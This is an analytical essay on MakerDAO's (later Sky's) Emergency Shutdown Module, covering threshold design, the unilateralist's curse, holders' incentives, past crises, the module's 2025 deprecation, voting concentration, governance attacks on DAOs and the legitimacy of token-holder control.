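The group does better than its members only because their mistakes are independent. If all ten rely on the same analyst and always agree, the false halt rate is 10% and the missed halt rate is 30%, no matter how many of them must consent.

Even occasional copying makes both kinds of error much more common. Suppose that one time in five, all ten holders follow the same source, which is as reliable as any one of them, and otherwise judge independently. With a rule of five, the false halt rate rises from 0.16% to 2.1%, and the missed halt rate roughly doubles to 9.8%. Adding more holders would not bring the two rates below 2% and 6%, because the extra holders would follow the same source too. MKR holders read the same forum and watched the same prices, so a convincing but false report of a bug would have reached all of them at once.

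A large holder causes a similar problem, so how concentrated MKR was matters as much as the threshold. The ESM counted tokens, so a rule of "five of ten" holds only if the tokens are evenly spread. If one of the ten can meet the threshold alone, the false halt rate rises to about 10%, because any false alarm by that person stops the system. The missed halt rate falls only from 4.7% to 3%. If the threshold is so high that the others can't reach it without the large holder, that person can block any halt, and the missed halt rate is at least 30%.

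### The unilateralist's curse

The 65% false halt rate when one holder can halt the system is an example of what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the group, but their estimates of the action's value contain random errors. If each acts on their own judgment, the person with the most favourable estimate decides, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

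The idea comes from auctions, where the winner has often paid too much. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the other bidders' estimates are a reason to think the winner overpaid.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which an action has a true value of −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about half with four people and 82% with ten. Nobody in this model is selfish or biased, so choosing trustworthy people doesn't solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues add that the unilateralist's curse is worse when an action is irreversible, as an ESM shutdown was. This is a reason to require more agreement for a permanent shutdown than for a pause.

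The curse also works in reverse when everyone must agree, because any one person can then block a good action. The paper's examples include the vetoes held by the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. In the table above, ten holders who must all agree miss 97% of emergencies.

One proposed remedy is for the people who could act to hold a majority vote and abide by the result. This works well when people are honestly mistaken, because one person's extreme estimate no longer decides the matter. But it can't work for the ESM, because a minority facing a malicious majority would need the attackers' votes to shut the system down.

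Another remedy is for each person to act only if the benefit seems large enough to allow for the chance that they are the group's most mistaken member. In one version of the model, where an action's true value is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best cutoff is an estimated value of 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. The ESM imposed a kind of cutoff by making people give up their tokens, since someone who thought a shutdown was only slightly better than doing nothing would be unlikely to give them up.

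The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects to treating unilateral action as a curse at all. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same objection themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have disagreed. They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They also accept that a tendency to act too readily may do some good where other pressures already hold people back.

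MKR holders were under strong pressure of that kind because they lost any tokens they sent to the ESM. By March 2025, according to MakerDAO's page for the module, the ESM had received a total of 0.001306 MKR, worth a couple of dollars.

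## Whether token holders would have used it

Making holders give up their MKR kept trolls and speculators away from the ESM, but it may have kept honest holders away too. The case for thinking so has four steps:

1. Holders who helped trigger a shutdown lost the MKR they deposited, and nobody guaranteed a refund.
2. A holder who learned of a fatal bug could instead sell before the news got out, and perhaps buy back cheaply later.
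3. A shutdown would protect everyone with money in the system, including MKR holders who had given up nothing.
4. Each holder would therefore do better to sell, or to let others pay, so too few would deposit.

*Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, the 2022 study that estimated the cost of an attack, says that selling tokens would probably be more profitable than depositing them. It gives the same reason for doubting that fire drills would prove much. A drill can test whether holders know how to trigger the module, but nobody in a drill has a reason to sell.

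### What each holder stood to gain

Suppose twenty holders own 15,000 MKR each, the shutdown threshold is 150,000 MKR, and the price is $1,500. They learn that a thief can empty the system. MKR falls to $75 if the theft succeeds, but only to $750 if a shutdown comes in time. The twenty can trigger a shutdown if each gives up half their tokens.

| What one holder does | What the other 19 do | What the holder has left |
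|---|---|---|
| Gives up half | Each give up half | $5.6 million |
| Keeps everything | Give up a little more to reach the threshold | $11.25 million |
| Keeps everything | Nothing | $1.1 million |
| Gives up half | Nothing | $0.6 million |
| Sells early at an average of $1,000 | Anything | $15 million |

If all twenty holders give up half their MKR, each ends up five times better off than if nobody acts. But each would do better still by keeping all their MKR while the others give some up, and selling early is better than either. A holder who sold early could buy 20,000 MKR at $750 after a shutdown and own a third more than before.

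Only a few holders could get out by selling. The market for MKR was so thin that a holder selling 15,000 MKR might well have averaged less than $1,000 per token. Any average above $375 would still have been better than giving up half. But if all twenty had tried to sell their combined 300,000 MKR, the last to sell would have received almost nothing.

The argument is therefore much stronger for a secret bug than for a hostile proposal, and malicious governance was the main reason to have an ESM. One person may discover a bug and sell quietly, but a proposal is public, so the price would probably collapse before most holders could sell. Those still holding MKR would then have to choose between giving up part of it and losing nearly all its value.

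### Getting enough people to deposit in time

Holders willing to pay still had to act together before a hostile majority could disable the module. Sky warns in its documentation that governance might also collude with miners, who once chose which transactions entered the blockchain, to block the shutdown call. Sky thought depositing tokens without enough partners might work if the governance delay was long, but called it very risky.

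A contract that took the tokens only after pledges reached the threshold would have helped. Nobody would lose tokens in a failed attempt, and a holder whose pledge would decide the outcome would have good reason to make it. In the example, if the other 19 have pledged 7,500 MKR each, the last holder ends up with $5.6 million by pledging and $1.1 million by refusing.

The contract that Sky recommended would have concealed the pledges, so a hostile majority couldn't have seen them. But holders couldn't have told whether their own pledge was decisive either, and some would have held back in the hope that others had already pledged enough.

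Delegates couldn't deposit other people's MKR, so they would have had to persuade each owner to give up tokens permanently before the governance delay ran out.

Defenders also needed to believe that a shutdown would work. MakerDAO's *Emergency Spell for Emergency Shutdown Governance Vulnerability* (2023) explained that governance could have upgraded one of the collateral contracts after a shutdown and used it to steal collateral. MakerDAO put a fix to an emergency vote that March. Before the fix, defenders could have surrendered 150,000 MKR without stopping a hostile majority from stealing the collateral.

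### Reasons to pay anyway

The cost of depositing was meant to deter frivolous shutdowns, but it favored people with money and outside interests as much as people with good judgment. An attacker who had bet on a fall in MKR could pay out of the expected profit, while an honest holder had to pay out of savings. Locking the tokens for a year instead would have been easier on honest holders, but it would also have let attackers recover whatever their tokens were still worth.

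Refunds would have solved only part of the problem. If the twenty holders in the example were certain of getting their tokens back, each would end up with $11.25 million after depositing, the same as a holder who deposited nothing. Holders would no longer gain by leaving others to deposit, but the early seller would still have $15 million. Refunds were also least certain after a governance attack, when they depended on people adopting a new copy of the system.

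Holders who kept their MKR could even have gained from the destruction of other holders' tokens. The 2022 study suggested that destroying more than 15% of all MKR might raise its price. If the total value of MKR stayed the same, each remaining token would be worth about 18% more.

Large holders had a better reason to act, because saving the system would protect the rest of their MKR. With the prices in the example, a group that owns *H* tokens and pays the whole threshold *T* does better than by doing nothing if

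**(H − T) × 750 > H × 75, or H > T / 0.9**

At a threshold of 150,000 MKR, the group would have needed more than 166,667 MKR, about a sixth of the supply in 2022. The twenty holders had 300,000 between them, so they would have qualified easily. At the later threshold of 500,000, the group would have needed over 555,000 MKR, enough to win any vote outright. Holders who also owned Dai or had large Vaults might have been willing to pay more.

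### Whether an unused lever could deter

MakerDAO's *G&R #163 Snippet*, a summary of the October 2021 governance call, describes the ESM as a "game theory mechanism" that protects a minority. On this view, it was meant to make an attack pointless, so a lack of deposits could be a sign that it was working.

How likely a shutdown had to be in order to deter an attacker depends on how much there was to steal. In August 2022 all MKR together was worth about $965 million, while the protocol held $8.7 billion, according to Haig, in *MakerDAO May Execute ‘Emergency Shutdown’ If Sanctions Hit DAI*. Suppose an attacker spends $965 million on winning one vote, loses all of it whatever happens, and steals everything unless a shutdown comes first. The attack breaks even when the chance of a shutdown is

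**1 − 0.965 / 8.7 = 89%**

Some of that collateral, $3.56 billion in USDC, would have been hard to steal because its issuer can freeze it. Without that money, the break-even chance is 81%. An attack could also have cost much less than $965 million, which would raise that figure. Either way, the threat that holders would make the sacrifice had to be close to certain to deter an attack, and it probably wasn't, given how hard it was to gather the tokens in time.

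### The record of deposits

By March 2025 the ESM had received 0.001306 MKR, less than a millionth of one percent of the 500,000 it then required. MakerDAO's page for the module lists three deposits, in February 2022, July 2022 and October 2023. The largest was 0.001 MKR, and the other two were too small to show at three decimal places. People probably made them as tests or out of curiosity.

This record doesn't prove that holders were unwilling to pay, because they may never have had a good reason to. Serious failures were common elsewhere in the industry, and Elem and Talmon attribute roughly $10 billion of losses to technical exploits that emergency mechanisms might have limited. But MakerDAO never faced a hostile majority that had begun to empty the system, though its members did discuss a shutdown during two crises of other kinds.

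### The crash of March 2020

On 12 March 2020, as markets fell early in the pandemic, ether dropped from about $194 to $124 in less than fifteen hours. The Ethereum network became so congested that many bidders couldn't take part in MakerDAO's auctions of seized collateral, and some who did take part won ether for almost nothing. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) puts the resulting shortfall at about 5.4 million Dai.

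MakerDAO's *Episode 77* (2020), a summary of that day's governance call, records one participant asking whether to consider an emergency shutdown. Another replied that now would be the time, though they had no MKR to vote with. A third called it "a catastrophic move". When someone asked how bad things needed to get, a speaker on risk said there was no set threshold. The speaker thought the test should be whether a shutdown would do less harm than selling new MKR to cover the debt, and preferred to sell MKR. Closing a position was easier than stopping the system for everyone, and the participant who had first raised a shutdown mentioned later in the call that they had just closed their own, for fear of losing all their collateral in an auction.

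Opinion on MakerDAO's forum also turned against a shutdown because Dai holders would have taken a loss, according to CoinDesk's *DeFi Leader MakerDAO Weighs Emergency Shutdown Following ETH Price Drop* (2020). As members understood the arrangement, MKR holders took the loss when the system failed. A shutdown would also have released about 2.4 million ether into a falling market. Modern Consensus' *Crisis at MakerDAO* quotes a statement from that night in which MakerDAO announced that it had no shutdown planned. CoinDesk's *MakerDAO Debts Grow as DeFi Leader Moves to Stabilize Protocol* (2020) reported that MakerDAO was still not pursuing one the next day, even as its bad debt grew.

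MakerDAO instead created and sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai. That diluted existing holders by about 2%, since there were about 986,000 MKR at the time, according to The Defiant's *Ether Plunge Tests DeFi Giant While Ripple Effects Have Just Begun* (2020). To use the ESM, MKR holders would have had to destroy 50,000 MKR and leave the shortfall to Dai holders. Even a holder who didn't mind the personal cost had good reason to refuse, so the episode provides little evidence of whether holders would have paid for a worthwhile shutdown.

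A crisis could make a shutdown much cheaper. When MKR fell by almost 60% to a low of $191, the cost of the 50,000 MKR needed for a shutdown dropped from roughly $24 million to about $9.6 million. The lower price would have helped attackers as much as defenders.

MakerDAO also had no plan when the crash came. CoinDesk quoted a forum administrator who said the community should already have had emergency procedures. Two weeks later, the agenda in MakerDAO's *Episode 83* (2020) included an Emergency Shutdown Working Group. Yet in 2022 the threshold study still found it unclear when anyone should use the ESM.

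### The sanctions of August 2022

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto payments come from. Centre, the consortium behind USDC, then froze the USDC at 38 addresses. This alarmed MakerDAO because USDC made up about a third of its collateral, most of it in the facility where users swapped USDC for Dai.

Christensen said that if the government sanctioned that facility, MakerDAO would have to shut down. Haig reports that Christensen planned to propose a committee, named Phoenix, to work out how to manage the shutdown. Christensen considered such sanctions unlikely, and no shutdown followed.

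This plan was more definite than any made in March 2020, but it was a poor test of the ESM. Christensen was describing a shutdown that MakerDAO as a whole would accept as unavoidable, and an executive vote could have carried it out without anyone giving up tokens. A shutdown might not have helped Dai holders much either, because if Centre had frozen MakerDAO's USDC, they would have received frozen tokens for at least a third of what the system owed them.

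### How Sky disabled the module

Sky disabled the ESM as one of eleven steps in replacing MKR with SKY. Its executive proposal of 15 May 2025 described the step in one sentence and gave no separate reason for it. The infinite threshold was in practice the largest number the contract can store, which has 78 digits. The change went live on 19 May, according to Sky's *Upgrade Timeline*.

Voters could easily have missed it. A poll on the upgrade process had opened on 5 May, and the summary in Sky's *Atlas Edit Weekly Cycle Proposal* (2025) doesn't mention the ESM. Christensen did give a reason for the upgrade as a whole. The Block's *Sky community mulls final proposal to replace MKR with SKY* quotes him calling the upgrade one of the last steps before Sky could cut its fixed costs to zero at the end of 2025.

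Sky had an obvious technical reason to retire the old ESM. The module accepted only MKR, which was losing its voting power, and the upgrade stopped people from converting SKY back into MKR. If Sky had left the ESM on, holders of a retired token could have shut down a system they no longer governed. But this doesn't explain why Sky didn't build a replacement that accepted SKY. It built new voting and delegation contracts for SKY, and at the official rate of 24,000 SKY per MKR, an equivalent threshold would have been 12 billion SKY.

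The burn-or-sell argument may be one reason Sky disabled the ESM. The 2022 study used that argument to suggest that MakerDAO disable the ESM by raising the threshold above the total supply of MKR. Sky used this method but didn't cite the argument. The auditors didn't assess the decision either, since ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Chief Migration Smart Contracts* (2025) excludes the economic effects of disabling the ESM.

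ChainSecurity warned that the change of token could leave the system open to attack. The new voting contract would not work until holders had locked up 2.4 billion SKY, equal to 100,000 MKR. If someone queued a hostile proposal just before the switch, the old voters would have no time to cancel it, and the new ones might not be ready before it took effect. A minority of holders could have protected the system during that gap by shutting it down, but the vote that created the gap also disabled the ESM. Sky was aware of the danger. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* describes an emergency vote it had passed in February in the name of protocol security.

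Sky's documentation now marks the ESM as deprecated. More recent work on emergencies has been narrower, such as an October 2026 poll that proposed moving the emergency procedure for a single component into Sky's central rules (Sky, 2026). But in 2025 Sky left the End contract, which would wind up the system, in place. ChainSecurity thought the contract's future use was unclear but suggested that governance itself might start a shutdown.

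### Protego and emergency spells

Sky still has two tools for acting without the governance delay. Protego, which Sky added in the vote that disabled the ESM, can cancel queued decisions. Emergency spells are small programs, written in advance, that each stop one part of the system.

| | ESM | Protego | Emergency spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | The whole protocol, for good | Decisions waiting to take effect | One component |
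| Who can use it | Anyone, once holders had deposited enough MKR | Whoever wins the token vote | Whoever wins the token vote |
| What it costs voters | The tokens they deposit | Nothing beyond locking tokens to vote | Nothing beyond locking tokens to vote |
| Can it defeat a hostile majority? | Yes, if a minority could reach the threshold | No | No |

Protego normally creates a proposal to cancel one queued decision, and holders vote for it as they would for any other proposal. In an extreme case, they can elect Protego itself as the winning proposal. Anyone, token holder or not, can then cancel anything in the queue.

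The emergency spells can stop new borrowing against a type of collateral, suspend auctions, freeze price feeds or halt swaps between stablecoins, among other things. They avoid the delay because certain contracts accept calls directly from the winning proposal. The spells never expire, so Sky can keep them ready and reuse them. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the DSS Emergency Spells Smart Contracts* (2025) reports that two of the spells that act on many types of collateral would have failed completely if a single contract had been incompatible, which could have mattered in a crisis. Sky corrected the code.

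For a crisis like March 2020, these tools are much better than a shutdown. On the call that day, one participant said nothing could change for 24 hours because of the governance delay. With an emergency spell, voters could have suspended the auctions as soon as the spell had enough support, without shutting down Dai or destroying any tokens.

The two tools offer no protection against a hostile majority, and ChainSecurity's audits of both assume that most token holders will vote honestly. An attacker who won the vote could even use the same emergency powers. For example, the attacker could freeze the price of ether while the market fell and then draw more Dai than the collateral was worth. Outvoted holders can still sell their SKY, and users can try to leave, but neither group can stop the system for everyone else.

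## How concentrated the power was

The tools that Sky has kept since 2025 protect users only if honest people hold most of the votes, so it matters how many people it takes to win a vote. The number of people needed to trigger the ESM mattered too, because a mechanism that lets a minority force a shutdown is much less safe if one person can use it alone.

How concentrated power was at MakerDAO depends on which tokens one counts. Nominal holdings are the tokens each address owns, votes cast are the tokens holders use in a vote, and delegated votes are tokens whose owners let someone else vote with them. Each count was relevant to a different power.

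| What to count | Why it mattered | Figure for MakerDAO |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal holdings | Only owners could deposit MKR in the ESM | 16 addresses held over half of all MKR (March 2024) |
| Votes cast | A proposal won by beating its rivals, even without half of all MKR | 15.1% of all MKR voted, on average (March 2024) |
| Delegated votes | Delegates could vote but couldn't use the ESM | 16 delegates had 65,990 MKR (November 2021) |

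*SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on decentralised autonomous organisations, measured how concentrated MakerDAO's voting power was in March 2024. If every holder voted, 16 large holders would have had to conspire to take control. But only about 15% of all MKR was usually voted, so anyone with slightly more than that could have outvoted all the usual voters. Even so, MakerDAO's turnout was about three times the average for the 26 organisations in the survey.

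The 16 delegates had almost twice as many votes as were cast in an average MakerDAO poll. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that delegates may also be cheaper to bribe than token owners, because they lose nothing when the token's price falls. However, most delegates have a reputation to protect.

### Addresses and people

The number of addresses holding tokens can differ from the number of people who own them, because one person can spread tokens over many addresses, and one address, such as an exchange's, can hold tokens for thousands of people.

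*Decentralization illusion in Decentralized Finance* (Sun, Stasinakis and Sermpinis, 2022) tracked MKR holdings from August 2019 to October 2021. Addresses with more than 100,000 MKR together held an average of 28% of the supply. Each held enough to trigger the ESM, whose threshold never exceeded 75,000 MKR in that period. But some of these addresses were probably exchanges or contracts. The voting contract held about 150,000 MKR in February 2020, and those tokens belonged to many voters.

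*Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* counted individual wallets instead. It took ten of them to reach 150,000 MKR, so the study described it as unlikely that any one person could trigger the module. At the original threshold of 50,000 MKR, at most four of those wallets would have been needed.

### What 638 polls showed

Sun and colleagues also collected the votes from 638 MakerDAO polls. Although 1,250 addresses voted at least once, only about 25 voted in a typical poll.

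| | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 24.6 | 5 | 146 |
| MKR voted | 36,097 | 260 | 131,555 |
| Largest voter's share | 52.7% | 20.3% | 98.5% |
| Winning option's share | 88.8% | 13.0% | 100% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

In the average poll, one voter cast more than half of the votes. Polls with low turnout push that average up. Across all polls combined, the largest voters cast about 47% of the MKR. Half of all voters never voted with more than one MKR. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz voted in only three polls but used more than 30,000 MKR each time.

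The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from zero when everyone has the same number of votes to nearly one when a single voter has almost all of them. An average of 0.84 is very high. But the coefficient does not reflect how many voters there are, so a poll with two equal voters would score zero. It also leaves out everyone who did not vote.

These polls overstate how easily someone could have seized the protocol, because most only recorded what holders wanted. Executive votes changed the code, and holders kept far more MKR locked up for those. But tokens weren't the only source of influence. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, note that anyone could submit a proposal to MakerDAO, but its voting site displayed only those that the Governance Facilitators put forward.

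Concentration might be harmless if owning so much of the system leads large holders to look after it, as Sky argued when it made the case for trusting MKR holders. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* tests a version of this argument with a model in which a large holder can gain privately from a proposal that hurts everyone else, but has to buy enough votes to pass it and loses money on their existing tokens. The temptation is strongest for someone with a medium-sized stake, because they can buy the remaining votes cheaply and lose little on the tokens they already own.

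Data from 570 organisations fit this pattern. Deposits grew more slowly where voting power was more concentrated, and most slowly where the largest holder had an intermediate share. These organisations vote through Snapshot, which records votes off the blockchain, so the data are only indirect evidence about MakerDAO.

### Holders who vote alike

Even separate people can act as one voter if they want the same things. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, therefore group voters by their interests before measuring concentration. One version of their score is

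**score = −log₂(share of tokens held by the largest bloc)**

If ten independent holders each have 10% of the tokens, the score is 3.3. If six of them always vote together, the largest bloc has 60% and the score drops to 0.7. If one bloc owns everything, the score is zero. Splitting one holder's tokens among a hundred addresses doesn't change the score, because all hundred belong to the same bloc.

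Nobody can observe interests directly, so in practice the method groups people by their voting records. Fábrega and colleagues tested it on Uniswap, a crypto exchange whose token holders vote once on a draft and again after discussion has settled the details. Voters should agree more in the second round, which would lower the score, and it fell from 0.78 to 0.66. A measure based only on token balances would have shown no change.

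People who never vote also form a bloc, which the paper calls the "inactivity whale". Their absence gives everyone else more power. If half of all tokens don't vote and small voters favour a proposal by two to one, large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can defeat it. Delegation usually reduces concentration, because it moves tokens from the inactive bloc to several people who vote differently, but it can increase it if one delegate collects too many.

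The method does not reliably distinguish control from agreement. In more than half of the polls that Sun and colleagues studied, the winning option got over 98% of the votes. Some voters may have followed a large holder because votes are public and people worry about their reputations. Others may have agreed with uncontroversial proposals, and their voting records would look the same. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving uncontroversial proposals less weight, but someone would have to decide which proposals qualify.

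In the ESM, ten wallet owners who trust the same source judge an emergency no better than one, as the calculation of false halts showed.

### What 50,000 MKR could have taken in 2020

On 7 February 2020, when winning proposals still took effect immediately, about 76,000 MKR supported the current executive proposal. According to *The Decentralized Financial Crisis*, that support often dropped below 50,000 MKR, worth $27.5 million. Anyone who put more MKR behind a malicious proposal could have taken about $470 million in ether. They could also have created unlimited Dai and sold it until the price collapsed.

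The system was weakest when holders were switching from an old proposal to a new one, because their votes were briefly split between the two. In mid-January 2020, support for the leading proposal fell from 120,000 MKR to 45,000.

An attacker buying 1,000 MKR a day could have bought enough for the attack in under two months. They could have spread the tokens over 100 accounts to avoid attention and still cast every vote within two Ethereum blocks, leaving defenders seconds to respond. With a flash loan, the attack would have cost about $15 in fees, although the lending pools didn't yet hold enough money to fund it.

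One holder already had enough MKR to attack the system without buying or borrowing more. After Zoltu's warning in December 2019, this holder put about 66,000 MKR behind the leading proposal, perhaps to protect it, and withdrew the tokens about a month later. The Maker team said it knew who this was. The researchers point out that the holder could have stolen the collateral. The same tokens would also have been enough to trigger the ESM, whose threshold was then 50,000 MKR, so one person may have been able to shut down Dai in the module's first months.

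The 24-hour governance delay gave honest holders time to cancel a winning proposal or trigger the ESM before anyone could access the collateral. It also made flash loans much less useful, because the borrower couldn't keep the tokens long enough to defend the proposal.

The delay didn't stop people from winning votes with borrowed tokens. In October 2020 a project called BProtocol took out a flash loan of ether, used it as security to borrow MKR, and voted with it to speed up a proposal. MakerDAO then added more safeguards. In January 2022 Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, allegedly borrowed a large amount of MKR to sway a poll about another stablecoin. He returned it without voting after people noticed, according to Feichtinger and colleagues.

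### The emergency vote of February 2025

Five years later, the most serious accusations of a takeover came from inside MakerDAO, by then called Sky, and each side accused the other.

Sky let MKR holders lock up their tokens in a service called the Seal Engine and borrow USDS, its newer dollar stablecoin, against them. An emergency vote in February 2025 changed the terms. Blockworks reported that the vote removed a 5% fee for withdrawing MKR, allowed much more borrowing and raised the annual fee on loans from 12% to 20%. Rekt's *Emergency Powers*, an anonymous and openly hostile account, adds that the vote doubled the borrowing limit and cut the required collateral from 200% of a loan to 125%.

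Christensen said the changes were needed to prevent a hostile takeover. He alleged that PaperImperium, a pseudonymous activist investor at GFX Labs, was working with investors who wanted influence over the protocol. Others linked the plan to Nexo, a crypto lender. Christensen had large loans backed by MKR on two outside services, Aave and Morpho, and the supposed plot included forcing those services to sell his collateral, which he called "laughable".

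PaperImperium denied any agreement with Nexo beyond exchanging opinions and called the affair an ordinary policy dispute. He accused Christensen of moving his debt to Sky, "where his collateral can vote". MKR in the Seal Engine could vote, unlike MKR pledged to the outside services. Critics also objected to the speed of the vote. Rekt says that GFX Labs' proposals, which asked for more openness about an $80 million budget, among other things, had followed the usual month-long review, and that Sky banned critics from its forum and chat server while the emergency vote went through.

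The public evidence for a plot was leaked screenshots of strategy discussions, which could show either a planned takeover or an investor gathering allies. The charge of consolidation is easier to assess because it holds whether or not there was a plot. The new terms let the founder borrow against his MKR and keep voting with it. That may have been a good defence against Nexo, but it worked by strengthening the person who was already in charge.

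It also made the system more fragile. When collateral is worth 200% of a loan, the price of MKR can fall by 50% before the loan is worth more than the collateral, but at 125% it can fall by only 20%. MKR is also unusually poor collateral for Sky to hold, because its price would probably collapse in any crisis at Sky. The higher borrowing fee compensated for some of this risk.

In a conflict like this, a minority might want a way to stop the majority. But neither side could realistically have used the ESM, because by then it required 500,000 MKR.

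### What defeated other attacks

Attacks on similar organisations suggest what protects a system from concentrated votes. Feichtinger and colleagues list 28 incidents, and Pahari and colleagues classify 16 of them as governance attacks, meaning attacks that a different way of making decisions would have prevented. Six of the 16 exploited bugs in the voting code. In the other ten, the attacker acquired tokens and voted with them.

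Five of those ten attacks failed. According to Pahari and colleagues, in each of the five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. They mention only one successful attack on an organisation with a vetoer, Yuan Finance, where an attacker who had bought 4% of the tokens won a vote and the vetoer didn't act in time. If there were no others, five of the six attacks on organisations with a vetoer failed, while all four on organisations without a vetoer succeeded.

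That pattern is striking, but it comes from a tiny sample and may be too simple. Indexed Finance, which managed crypto portfolios, had no such protector in November 2023 when someone bought enough tokens to try to take its treasury through a proposal. One of the founders called on holders to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the attacker had bought too few tokens.

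The 2024 attack on Compound, a lending service, shows why turnout is a poor defence. A group with 29 wallets spent four months buying tokens and borrowed more. Other holders suspected that it had about 325,000 votes, but it had over 680,000. Its first two proposals failed, and fewer people opposed each new attempt. On the third, 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. Compound appointed a vetoer afterwards. MakerDAO's voting never closed, so an attacker there could surprise other voters at any time, not just before a deadline.

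A veto shifts concentrated power to whoever holds the veto. At Venus, another lending service, a proposal to take over the treasury won a majority after its author promised supporters $29 million in tokens. The developers cancelled it, which saved the treasury but also showed that they could overrule any vote.

### Power to stop and power to act

If some people are going to have a lot of power anyway, letting them stop a system seems safer than letting them change it. MakerDAO in February 2020 allows an unusually direct comparison of the two powers, because on a day when voter turnout was low, about 50,000 MKR was enough to stop the system or to change it.

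A holder who used those tokens to win an executive vote could have taken $470 million and kept the tokens. A holder who put them into the ESM would have lost $27.5 million and could have done a great deal of harm, but couldn't have taken the collateral, which would have gone back to the users. By contrast, Beanstalk's emergency function let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal at once, and a thief used it to empty the system.

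The comparison is less reassuring if someone can profit from a halt, for instance by betting on a fall in prices. Threatening a halt might be enough. Suppose a group with 150,000 MKR had threatened in August 2022 to shut down Dai unless users paid it not to. Carrying out the threat would have destroyed the group's own tokens, worth about $150 million, so users might not have believed it. But if the group had also taken a large short position, the threat would have been believable. Losing even 2% of the $8.7 billion in the protocol would have cost users $174 million, so they would have had good reason to pay.

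Something like this happened at Indexed Finance, with the defenders making the threat. Fearing another attack, they had proposed locking the treasury away forever. A second attacker then bought enough votes to outvote them, but the defenders' proposal would take effect first. Neither side wanted to destroy the money, so they negotiated, and the attacker gave up in return for about $10,000. The threat saved most of the treasury, but it also gave the two sides something to negotiate over.

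Halts can also do harm by preventing repairs. *A new defence against governance attacks*, a proposal to MakerDAO, would have given a minority of MKR holders a milder power than emergency shutdown. In its example, holders who locked up 50,000 MKR for a month would have let anyone cancel all pending decisions for a week. The rest of the system would have kept running, and the holders would have got their tokens back. The week would have helped large holders in particular, because many kept their MKR with custodians and couldn't move it within the 48-hour governance delay. But a hostile minority could have used the same week to block the repair of a flaw while exploiting it. The proposal lists this drawback but doesn't estimate how likely it was.

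For a minority, though, the main weakness of a power to stop the system is that whoever wins a vote can remove that power, so the concentration of votes cast also determined who controlled the ESM. At the level of support that winning proposals had in December 2024, a group with about 15% of the tokens needed to trigger the ESM could have disabled it, as long as no rival proposal received more support.

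## Whether those affected should have a say

Only MKR holders could shut Dai down. People with all their savings in Dai and borrowers with collateral in Vaults had no part in the decision unless they also owned MKR. MakerDAO's shutdown instructions cover how MKR holders trigger a shutdown and vote on a relaunch, and how everyone else claims collateral. MKR voters also chose how long Dai holders would have to wait to claim their collateral.

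Whether this was acceptable is a question of legitimacy, which here means the right to decide for others. People have a reason to accept a legitimate decision even when they dislike it. Goodin explains in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that people ought to obey legitimate laws, and don't just have an incentive to.

Legitimacy is different from competence and credibility. A team of security auditors might recognise a fatal bug before anyone else, but that skill gives them no right to close other people's accounts. A speculator with enough MKR and a large bet against ether could make a credible threat to shut Dai down without being competent or entitled to do so.

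Holders of SPELL, the governance token of the Abracadabra protocol, used this kind of power in October 2026, when they voted to wind down the project behind the stablecoin Magic Internet Money. The proposal passed on its second attempt, after Abracadabra had cut the quorum from 3 billion SPELL to 300 million, according to Harrison (2026) in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*. The stablecoin that the project's users held did not count toward the quorum.

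### Including everyone affected

One view is that everyone affected by a decision should take part in making it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) describes the underlying intuition that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are subject to forces they can barely control.

Goodin proposed a precise version in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). The decision-makers should include everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". The wording is broad because, if only the people affected by the actual outcome could vote, nobody would know who the voters were until the vote was over. Goodin concludes that ideally everyone in the world would have a vote on everything. He accepts that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people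 care so little about strangers.

Token weighting fails this test because it leaves out everyone who holds Dai or has a Vault but owns no MKR. The problem is who can belong to the minority that could trigger the ESM, not that a minority could trigger it. Goodin points out that democracy is more than majority rule and that letting a minority force something can be useful, for example when a few legislators can demand a recorded vote.

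Goodin's principle also fits the ESM poorly. He argues that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and make no difference to the outcome. But the ESM counted only deposits in favour of a shutdown, so random support would have brought one closer, with no opposing votes to offset it. A shutdown would also affect some outsiders with strong interests of the wrong kind, such as a rival company or a speculator betting on a crash, and Goodin's wording doesn't exclude them.

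Goodin would appoint guardians for people who can't act on their own interests, such as children. A guardian needs to know those interests and be willing to act on them even when the guardian's own interests differ. MKR holders sometimes behaved like guardians, as in March 2020, when they covered the bad debt instead of leaving it to Dai holders. But they could have chosen otherwise, and Dai holders, unlike children, could have spoken for themselves.

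*Defining the demos* rejects this approach entirely, arguing that a group may run its own affairs as it likes but may not harm outsiders, so the remedy for harm is to forbid it rather than to give the victims a vote. MakerDAO could have partly applied this principle by paying Dai holders before Vault owners, as the original version of Dai did, which would have protected Dai holders in many cases. But if all the collateral is worth less than the Dai, someone has to lose money, and a ban on harming outsiders doesn't settle who.

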